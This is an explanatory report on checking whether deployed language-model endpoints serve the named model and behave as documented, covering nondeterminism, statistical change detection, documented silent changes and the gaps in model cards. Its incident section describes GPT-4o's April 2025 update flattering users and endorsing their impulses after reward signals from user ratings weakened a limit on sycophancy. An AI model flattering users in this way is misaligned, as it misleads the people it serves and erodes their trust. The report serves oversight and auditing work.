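# Verifying the identity and behaviour of deployed AI models over time: documentation and runtime monitoring

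## What is served under a model's name, and what can be checked

Most people who use a large language model send text over the internet to a company that runs it, specify the model they want by name, and receive text back. The organisation that trained the model is its *developer*, and the organisation that runs the service is the *provider*. One organisation can be both. Anthropic, for example, trains the Claude models and serves them itself, though customers can also get them through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An *endpoint* is an address at which users can query one named model at one provider, usually through an API, the interface that lets other software send requests.

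The user of an endpoint sees a model's name, some documents about the model, and its answers, but not the system that produces them. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point to several groups that depend on that system: software developers who do not want their applications to break, researchers who need to repeat their experiments, and regulators who assess a model once and then assume that the provider keeps serving it.

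### From request to answer

A request may pass through a *reseller*, which forwards it to another provider under a model name the reseller cannot prove is accurate. OpenRouter, a large reseller, connects users to more than 60 providers. Settings can also get lost on the way. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, a user who sends the sampling settings that the previous Sonnet model accepted will get an answer produced without them.

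The provider's software puts a *system prompt* before the user's words. This prompt gives standing instructions on role, tone and limits, and the user usually cannot see it. If the model has tools, such as web search or access to files, the model also reads their results, so its answer to the same question can change because a web page has changed. Safety filters screen the request, the answer or both. Many are *classifiers*, smaller AI models that sort text into allowed and disallowed, and a provider can set them to block a request or send it to a different model.

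A router then picks a server. Large services run many servers, not all with the same chips or software version. The server holds the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers set during training, and the provider chooses how precisely to store them. Storing them at lower numerical precision, called *quantisation*, saves memory and money but slightly changes the outputs.

The server cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens and the weights it computes a score, the logit, for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. For a token $i$ with logit $z_i$,

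$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that makes the choice more or less random. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 0.5 the first rises to 87%. As the temperature nears zero the first token takes everything, and a setting of exactly zero conventionally means "always pick the top token". The server draws one token, appends it to the text, and computes again for the next.

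*Log probabilities* are the natural logarithms of the probabilities at temperature 1, in this example about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. Some endpoints return a few of them with each token. They carry far more information than the text, which shows only the chosen token and not how its probability compared with those of the alternatives.

Users of some recent models cannot choose the temperature. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* specifies that Amazon's cloud business accepts only the value 1.0 for one recent Claude model. Other settings now matter more. OpenAI's *Model guidance* lists five levels of reasoning effort for GPT-6.1 Sol, from low to max, all under one model name. The *inference stack* is the software, hardware and settings that turn weights into answers, and a provider can change any part of it without changing the model's name.

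### Fixed weights do not fix behaviour

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research must apply to use Mythos. Someone who checked only the underlying model could not tell the two products apart, but could probably do so by comparing their answers to a few virology questions.

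Classifiers examine every request to Fable and everything else the model takes in, including memory, search results and files, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. When a classifier flags a request about offensive hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, may answer instead; for biology, the substitute is Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's apps show a notice and label the answer with the model that wrote it. Through the API, a flagged request instead ends with a code giving the reason, unless the customer has configured a substitute.

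Anthropic also revises the filters separately from the model. When the earlier Fable 5 launched in June 2026, its safeguards fired in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Two months later, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier and cut biology-related handovers by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). The name stayed Fable 5, and the announcement describes no change to the model behind the filter. The new classifier reached Anthropic's own services first, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's to follow. In the meantime, a harmless question about a blood test could be answered at one provider and blocked at another.

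### Three questions

Someone who wonders whether a model is "really" the one on the label may have any of these in mind:

1. Is this the named model?
2. Is it the same as before?
3. Does it still behave as documented?

Whether a service is running the named model and whether it has changed are separate questions. After the August update, Fable 5 was still the named model, but users no longer got the same thing as before. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, detected the switch from outside and then found it in the company's public changelog. Someone who started monitoring that endpoint in February could have found it steady, even though it was not serving the named model. A provider that has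 served a quantised copy since its first day would look just as steady.

A model served under the right name can still fail to behave as documented. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's answers although nobody had swapped the model, and at the worst point they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Documented behaviour can also survive a change to what is served. At the provider Chutes, Chauvin and colleagues saw the returned tokens change while the probabilities stayed the same, probably because someone had made a superficial change to the tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. Even a genuine, unchanged endpoint can fail to match its documents if the developer measured the model under conditions the user does not get. For example, a score obtained at maximum reasoning effort would be little guide to how GPT-6.1 Sol performs at its default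 setting of medium.

"Is this the named model?" is the least precise of the three questions. Whether a quantised copy of a model still counts as that model depends on what the provider promised, and a provider that gives only a name has promised little. Most statistical work avoids the question by treating two endpoints as equal only if they produce the same distribution of answers to every prompt. This standard is so strict that a provider could fail it by changing the hardware the model runs on.

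### What the checker can reach

The available methods depend on the level of access. The highest level, usually called white-box, includes the weights, so the checker can run the model, inspect its internal calculations and compare files. The middle level, grey-box, gives access to log probabilities. The lowest, black-box, is text only, so the checker sends prompts and collects answers. However, the term "grey-box" is used for very different kinds of evidence. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) applies it to any limited view of a model's inner workings, including sampling probabilities. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to an investigator who has the deployment logs, system prompts and records of tool use, but none of the model's internals.

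Only a minority of endpoints offer the middle level of access, log probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues queried the endpoints listed on OpenRouter, and 710 responded. Of those, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities, between 5 and 20 per token, and the rest returned only text.

When anyone can download a model's weights, a checker has full access to a *reference model*, a copy trusted to be the named one. The checker still has no access to the provider's server, so they must infer from the outputs which model is running there.

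*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, a 2024 paper on auditing, argues that auditors should have at least text-only access, partly because it yields evidence about the actual system. The paper also calls the results of such audits "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system would behave in practice, but that is too strong for a remote service. The results show only what the endpoint returned to those prompts at that time, and a provider that recognises an auditor's prompts can treat them differently.

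*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* treats documents separately from the three levels of access. It uses the term "outside-the-box" access for information about how a developer built and deployed a system.

### Why identical requests get different answers

Answers vary by design above temperature zero, and on nearly all services they also vary at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by Horace He at Thinking Machines Lab (September 2025), explains why. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

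The same prompt can produce different outputs because the server is also handling other people's requests. It processes requests in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is. To keep the chip fully occupied, the low-level programs that do the arithmetic split long sums differently for small and large batches. This changes the order of addition and therefore the rounding, which shifts the logits slightly. Where two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one is chosen, and every later token depends on that choice. The variation is often attributed to parallel hardware, on which many calculations finish in an unpredictable order, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one graphics chip, gives results identical to the last bit.

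Batch size can visibly change a model's answers, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab asked one model, Qwen3-235B, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". When the lab rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were the same. The rewritten arithmetic was slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 with the faster of two deterministic versions.

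LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the fix to SGLang, a widely used serving system, but an outsider cannot assume that a given provider has switched it on. Batch size is also not the only source of variation. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of the graphics chips can significantly change answers, especially in reasoning models, where a small early discrepancy can alter the rest of a long chain of thought.

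### Telling a change from chance

Two different answers to one prompt therefore don't prove that they came from different models. The checker has to collect many answers from each source and use a *two-sample test* to judge whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce.

Suppose someone tosses a coin 100 times on Monday and gets 50 heads, then on Friday tosses what is supposedly the same coin 100 times and gets 66. The *null hypothesis* is that the chance of heads was the same on both days. To test it, they pool the 200 results, shuffle them, deal them into two groups of 100 and note the gap in heads between the groups. They repeat this several thousand times. The *p-value* is the share of shuffles with a gap at least as large as the real one, which was 16. Here it is about 0.03, so if the chance of heads had not changed, a gap of 16 or more would occur about 3% of the time.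 People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is the same.

The checker must fix a threshold in advance, commonly 0.05, and declare a change when the p-value falls below it. At 0.05, even if the coin never changes, the checker will declare a change in up to 5% of tests, and each such declaration is a *false alarm*. Testing an endpoint every hour at this threshold allows more than 400 false alarms a year.

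*Power* is the probability that a test detects a real difference. If Friday's coin lands heads 60% of the time and Monday's 50%, a test with 100 tosses of each will detect the difference only about one time in four. With 500 tosses of each, it will do so nearly nine times in ten. When a low-power test finds no difference, that is weak evidence that nothing changed. Increasing the power requires more tosses or, for a model, more paid requests.

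A stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms but less power, so researchers often compare detectors by their *AUC*, which does not depend on the threshold. The AUC is the probability that a detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed case than to a randomly chosen unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Users cannot predict from the AUC how many false alarms they will get in service, because that depends on the threshold they pick.

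The same shuffling works for a language model, with answers or sets of log probabilities in place of coin tosses. An endpoint may not be serving the named model if its outputs differ from those of a trusted copy, and it may have changed if they differ from its own earlier outputs. Neither result settles whether the model behaves as documented, because a test with enough samples will detect even a coin that has gone from 50% heads to 50.5%. The p-value doesn't measure whether a difference that small matters.

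## How served models have changed without notice

A *silent change* is an unannounced change in what users get from a model. In most of the well-documented cases, the provider looked for a cause because people had noticed odd answers and complained, not because a statistical test had detected a change. The cause was often a server fault, a new line in the system prompt or a different default setting, and rarely a swapped model.

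Most of what outsiders know about these causes comes from the providers.

### Server faults at Anthropic in 2025

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline in the quality of Claude's answers in August and September 2025 to three overlapping bugs. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and each needs its own version of the serving software.

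Starting on August 5, the first bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for a forthcoming version that could take in a million tokens at once. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across servers sent many more to the wrong ones, and the share peaked at 16% two days later. The routing was also "sticky", so a user who reached a wrong server would probably get it again for follow-up questions. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one misrouted message. On Amazon's cloud service, the share of Sonnet 4 requests that were misrouted never rose above 0.18%.

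On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use Google's chips. The servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that did not belong in the answer, so the answer to an English question could have a Thai word in the middle.

The third bug affected how the servers picked the next token. Claude is too large for one chip, so many chips must compare results to find the most probable tokens. Some steps ran at 16-bit precision and others at 32-bit, and when they ranked different tokens as most probable, the top token could be dropped. Anthropic had patched one form of the problem in December 2024. In August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the patch, which had been hiding another fault. A fast, approximate method for finding the top tokens sometimes gave completely wrong results, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain model configurations.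 The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed this bug in Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected it in two other models.

Anthropic's own evaluations missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches the right answer. The evaluations were also too noisy to detect a small drop in the average. If misrouted requests scored 20 percentage points lower on a benchmark and 0.8% of requests were misrouted, the average would fall by 0.16 points, but a score of 80% on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.3 points. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms. When complaints jumped on August 29, nobody at first connected them to that day's routing change.

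Users began complaining in early August, and Anthropic opened an investigation late that month. On September 12, Anthropic's status page, *Model output quality* (2025), reported that the company had found the causes. The company published the full postmortem by September 17, six weeks after the first bug appeared. In it, Anthropic denies ever lowering quality because of demand or server load. The dates and technical detail make the account credible, but no outsider could check it against the servers. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, which could catch routing faults that begin after release.

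A similar fault occurred on August 14, 2026, when OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra intermittently returned incomplete or malformed answers for about 11 hours, according to IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026), which copies OpenAI's status notices. OpenAI told users about it while still investigating.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI changed the model itself when it updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was *sycophantic*. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

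OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller account of the April update. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several *reward signals* score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

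In OpenAI's pre-release tests, the update scored well on most standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the other results were positive. None of OpenAI's deployment tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for its models' behaviour explicitly discourage it. The user trial was poorly suited to finding the problem, since people tend to approve of a model that flatters them.

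OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. In less than a week, a regular user could have used the old model, the new one, the new one with a different prompt, and then the old one again, all under the name GPT-4o.

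OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information. It promised to announce even small updates in future. In August 2026 it announced one in *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), telling users to expect more focused answers. The model's name again stayed the same.

### Three changes to Grok's instructions

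Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users reading its system prompt found an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and said an employee had made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed it after users pointed it out. Users could identify the exact cause because xAI let them read the prompt.

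For several hours on May 14, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 that morning had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI admitted the change had bypassed its review process. SpaceDaily reported that xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts and set up a round-the-clock monitoring team.

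Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account. At about 11 p.m. on July 7, an update to the surrounding code unexpectedly brought back old instructions, including one to reply "just like a human" and another not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI noticed the bad answers the next morning and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. xAI then tried removing parts of the prompt to find the lines responsible.

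xAI's explanation changed over those few days. On July 9, Musk described Grok as "too compliant to user prompts", while the company's statement two days later blamed the old instructions.

By July, xAI was publishing Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. But the programmer Simon Willison found that the published history did not contain the line about political correctness that xAI had blamed. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, so users could not rely on them to match the live prompt. Even so, xAI disclosed more than Google DeepMind and Meta, which published no system prompts for their most advanced systems, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025).

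### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

In early 2026, users of Claude Code complained for about two months that Claude had got worse. After Anthropic published its findings, Willison (2026) wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to changes in the tool around the model. The API was unaffected, so someone testing Claude through the API could correctly have found no change while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

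On March 4, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. Anthropic's own tests had shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort. A message in the program explained the change, but most users kept the new default, and many felt that Claude had become less capable. Anthropic restored the old setting on April 7. The same document states that the company never intentionally degrades its models. The change is consistent with that statement because it left the model itself unaltered, but Anthropic had knowingly traded some of the product's quality for speed.

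A second change, on March 26, was meant to save money for users who returned to a session after more than an hour away. Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning only once. Because of a bug, it deleted that reasoning again at every later turn, so Claude had less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. Users noticed that Claude forgot things, repeated itself and made odd choices of tools. Human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test did not catch the bug, partly because it appeared only in sessions that had been left idle. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder for staff to reproduce. Anthropic fixed it on April 10.

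On April 16, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. It had tested the instruction internally for several weeks and found no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. It withdrew the instruction on April 20. The three changes had started at different times and affected different groups of users, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline.

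### Requests sent to a different model

In July and August 2026, paying ChatGPT users reported that when they selected GPT-5.6 Pro, they seemed to get a much weaker model. Several inspected the data that OpenAI's servers sent to their browsers and posted what they found in *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on OpenAI's forum. The data listed the requested model as GPT-5.6 Pro and the "resolved" model as GPT-5.5 mini, while the screen still showed Pro, with no warning. One user also gave the same prompt to five settings and graded the answers without knowing which was which, and Pro came last. The server data is much better evidence than this single-prompt test, which proves little, because the data came from OpenAI and several users found the same mismatch.

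OpenAI eventually replied in the thread *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded* that it may temporarily limit access to some models "based on account activity", even for paying customers. It declined to describe the checks in detail and did not confirm which model had answered. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting model feature access* lists failed logins and access from unknown locations among the possible reasons for a temporary downgrade. In a second thread, *Possible GPT-5.6 Sol routing mismatch*, one user described four days of silent downgrades before a security warning appeared. Another saw normal service return on August 26, nearly seven weeks after the earliest dated complaint in the first thread. A later post said that OpenAI had deployed a fix that helped some users.

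If OpenAI routes requests by account, a test from one account may be weak evidence of what another customer gets. One complainant found that Pro worked for five days on a friend's account, on the same device.

Companies that pass requests on can also redirect them. During an outage on July 20, 2026, GitHub (2026) told programmers that it was automatically rerouting traffic for GPT-5.3 Codex, but did not say where. Users could not tell from the notice whether they would get a different model or the same model from another source.

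Some of the best evidence from 2026 about companies that host downloadable models comes from outside tests. In January, Chauvin and colleagues detected changes to DeepSeek-V3-0324 at two hosts, Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud. A third host, Together AI, had just announced that it was redirecting requests for that model to DeepSeek-V3.1, so the researchers suspected the other two had done the same. Their method could show that the answers had changed, but not which model had replaced the old one. Of the eight lasting changes they found, a public changelog directly confirmed only Together AI's Mistral redirect.

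### Why impressions of decline mislead

The complaints about Claude were justified in both 2025 and 2026, but users can also perceive a decline when the model hasn't changed. People tend to give a model harder work as they come to trust it. A programmer who starts with short scripts and moves on to a large codebase will see more failures from the same model. Users' expectations also rise, so an answer that seemed remarkable in the first week seems ordinary by the tenth. They also remember a failure that wasted an afternoon better than they remember the successes, especially if they have just read that the model is getting worse.

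Chance adds to the effect. Suppose a model fails one task in ten, and a million people each give it ten tasks in a week. Even if the model never changes, about 13,000 of them will see it fail at least four times. If a few hundred of those people post about it, it will look as though something has gone wrong.

Users who rely on impressions can also miss a real problem, as OpenAI's trial users did when they liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. A complaint is more useful when it includes evidence others can check, such as a Thai word in an English answer, a server log, or dated answers to the same prompt from before and after the suspected change. Anthropic said that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find the Claude Code faults.

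### What each cause alters

In this table, "weights" means the weights that produced the answer, so sending a request to a different model counts as a change of weights even if nobody altered the original model. "Settings" are options sent with a request, such as reasoning effort.

| Cause | Case | Weights | Stack | Prompt | Routing | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server fault | Claude, 2025 | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
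| Model update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes | No | Briefly, to limit the damage | No | No |
| Prompt change | Grok, three times in 2025 | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Change to the surrounding tool | Claude Code, 2026 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Account restriction | GPT-5.6 Pro, 2026, from user reports | Probably | Unknown | Unknown | Probably | Unknown |
| Redirected model name | Mistral-7B at Together AI, 2026 | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Yes | Unknown |

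## Reading model cards and datasheets for claims that can be checked

A checker can test whether a model behaves as documented only if its documentation contains claims precise enough to test. *Model cards*, which describe trained models, and *datasheets*, which describe datasets, became common after 2018. Large developers now publish *system cards*, which are much longer and also cover the safeguards around a model.

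### What a model card records

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers publish one or two pages with each trained model, in nine sections:

1. Model details, such as the developer, date, version, type of model and licence
2. Intended use, including uses the developer advises against
3. Factors that may affect performance, such as the people, equipment or surroundings involved
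4. Metrics, with the reasons for choosing them
5. Evaluation data
6. Training data
7. Quantitative analyses, meaning results broken down by those factors
8. Ethical considerations
9. Caveats and recommendations

Breaking down results by group was central to the proposal. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that three commercial systems for classifying gender from photographs were almost perfect on lighter-skinned men but wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women, a gap that a single average would have hidden.

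One of the paper's two sample cards covers the toxicity classifier in Jigsaw's Perspective API, which scores how toxic a comment is likely to seem. The card compares two versions on artificial comments that differ only in the identity term. Version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated the terms much more evenly. Anyone using version 5 but relying on version 1's results would have expected errors that Jigsaw had largely fixed, so Mitchell and colleagues wanted a new card with every release.

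"Model Cards for Model Reporting" described practitioners using cards to track a model's performance over time. But it warned that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)" and that no standard was likely to prevent misleading cards soon. It also recommended outside audits.

### What a datasheet records

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet of its operating characteristics and test results. It lists questions for dataset creators in seven groups: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing, uses, distribution and maintenance. The maintenance questions cover who hosts the dataset, whether there is a list of errors, how users will learn of updates, and what happens to old versions. For datasets that depend on outside material such as web pages, there are also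 questions about whether anyone guarantees that the material will stay online and unchanged, and whether an archived copy exists.

Dataset creators have reasons to leave information out of datasheets. When Gebru and colleagues tested their datasheet questions with product teams at two large technology companies, the teams tended to avoid the questions about law and ethics if these were grouped in one section, so the researchers spread them across the other sections.

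An engineer who doubts a capacitor's datasheet can measure the capacitor, but most people who use a trained model never get the data behind it, so they cannot check the dataset's datasheet in the same way. Gebru and colleagues accepted this limit and wrote that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof" of what a dataset contains.

### System cards in 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, is more than 200 pages long. The two differ only in their safeguards, so the card documents the safeguards as well as the model.

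The card for their November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, has chapters on training, dangerous capabilities, cybersecurity, safeguards, and safety when the model acts as an agent. It also includes findings from METR, an outside evaluation group, and an assessment of the model's welfare. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the card chapter by chapter. Anthropic organises much of its cards around what a model could do if misused or acting on its own initiative, whereas Mitchell and colleagues organised theirs around the groups of people a model might treat unequally.

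A card this long contains many more claims to check. However, outsiders can't repeat some of the most important tests, because the public service's safeguards are meant to block questions about making weapons.

### How complete the documents are

The largest study of model cards found that most lacked the part a checker needs most. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, examined 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, as they stood on October 1, 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43%) had a card, although these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The researchers used keywords to detect which sections each card contained:

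| Section | All cards | Cards of the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by topic and found performance figures in only 27% of the evaluation sections, or about 4% of all cards. The true share may be higher, because automated sorting misses some unusual wording. The effort of writing a card hardly explains the gaps on its own, since a member of the team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models with little or no documentation in about 40 minutes each.

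*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports much better documentation, with evaluation metrics in over 90% of 100 Hugging Face cards. This is weak evidence of improvement, because the sample was small and a card can name a metric without giving a reproducible result.

The best evidence on what the big companies disclose comes from *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025), the newest edition of a survey that began in 2023. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed on 89% of them, and the companies could then dispute the results. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

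The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the two averages aren't directly comparable because only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, the researchers made several others stricter, and the set of companies changed. Only 7 companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. Some companies did disclose less. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

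A checker learns more from individual indicators than from the average. Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions. Companies earned 15% of the available points for describing the properties of their training data. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for disclosing information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture.

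Documentation can also get worse from one release to the next. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) applied 24 of the index's indicators to the documents for 41 models or groups of models, all with downloadable weights. It covered only *pretraining*, the first and largest stage of training. The mean score was 8.9. In 24 comparisons between successive releases in the same family, the score fell in 11, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

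A total score can stay the same between releases even when some information is no longer disclosed. OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 both scored 17, but OLMo 3 gained three items and lost three others. Meta disclosed the data sources for the first Llama model and the proportion drawn from each, but published no equivalent breakdown for Llama 2 or Llama 3.1. Islam and Zaman gave a later model credit for earlier documents only where the developer stated that the information still applied. A checker should be equally strict, because a statement about an earlier model may not be true of a later one.

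Scores from different surveys are not comparable. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, gave 39 models an average of 64% on 21 questions based on the documentation requirements of the EU's AI Act. Islam and Zaman's mean is equivalent to 37%, but they asked for much more detail about training, so both figures could be right.

Extensive disclosure is possible but uncommon among prominent models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative requires of open-source AI. Yet all 14 entries in Islam and Zaman's most open group, which includes OLMo and Marin, had training code and enough information for others to reproduce the data.

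### What an accurate card leaves open

Even a complete and accurate model card describes only one version at one time. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Two days later, it revised its description of the safeguards on requests about developing advanced language models. Under the new arrangement, flagged requests went to an Opus model, so anyone still using the June 9 text had an outdated description of the safeguards.

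A checker should therefore save a dated copy of the model card and look for revisions. Even where the law requires a developer to keep documents up to date, the service can change before the document does.

A card's scores also depend on how the developer ran the tests. In the same revision, Anthropic corrected the effort level at which Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulation of running a vending-machine business, from "max" to "high". Anthropic also changed one test condition in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from a limit of a million tokens to an unlimited budget. Someone who had repeated that test with the million-token limit might have got a lower score and wrongly suspected a problem with the endpoint. Safeguards can also lower a score by blocking harmless test questions that the model could have answered correctly. In the score table on Anthropic's *Claude Fable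 5.2* page, the results for Fable are with safeguards on unless a note specifies otherwise.

The most basic limit of a model card is that it can't show which model a server is running. If a provider serves a heavily quantised copy of Llama 3.1, Meta's card remains true of the model Meta released but doesn't describe what that provider's customers get, and Meta may not know about the change. A developer can sign the weights cryptographically so that anyone with the file can confirm where it came from, but API customers can't make this check because they never receive the file.

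### Claims about training data

Claims about training data are especially hard for outsiders to check. ARC-AGI-1 tests abstract reasoning with visual puzzles, some public and some not. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 first stated that the company had trained the model on only the public training puzzles. Anthropic then corrected this, because it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test puzzles. It also replaced a chart of scores on the public test puzzles with one for the "semi-private" puzzles, which it had not used in training.

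The correction matters because a model can do well by remembering puzzles it has already seen. An outsider could hardly have found the mistake by querying Claude. Asking a model what it was trained on is no substitute for records, because the model can give a confident but false answer.

The usual technical approach is *membership inference*, which tries to determine whether a particular text was in the training data. Models tend to give higher probabilities to text they were trained on. In the simplest version, the tester calculates the model's average loss on a text of $n$ tokens,

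$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log P(x_t\mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$. A low loss means that the model found the text easy to predict. If $L$ falls below a chosen threshold, the tester concludes that the text was in the training data.

A model can have a low loss on a text it wasn't trained on. For example, it will predict a standard legal notice easily if it was trained on thousands of similar ones. Developers also tend to train on most texts only once or a few times, so a single text has little effect on the model. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested several methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data, using models whose training data was public. In most settings the methods barely beat guessing. Some earlier successes had come from comparing old texts in the training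 data with newer texts outside it, so the methods could have been detecting the texts' dates.

*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) reports better results from a method that requires far more computation. Hayes and colleagues trained many comparison models, some with a given text and some without it, to learn how the text's presence changed the loss. Even so, the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A customer of a closed model cannot train such comparison models because the developer keeps the data and training code private. Most endpoints don't return the log probabilities that even the simple test needs.

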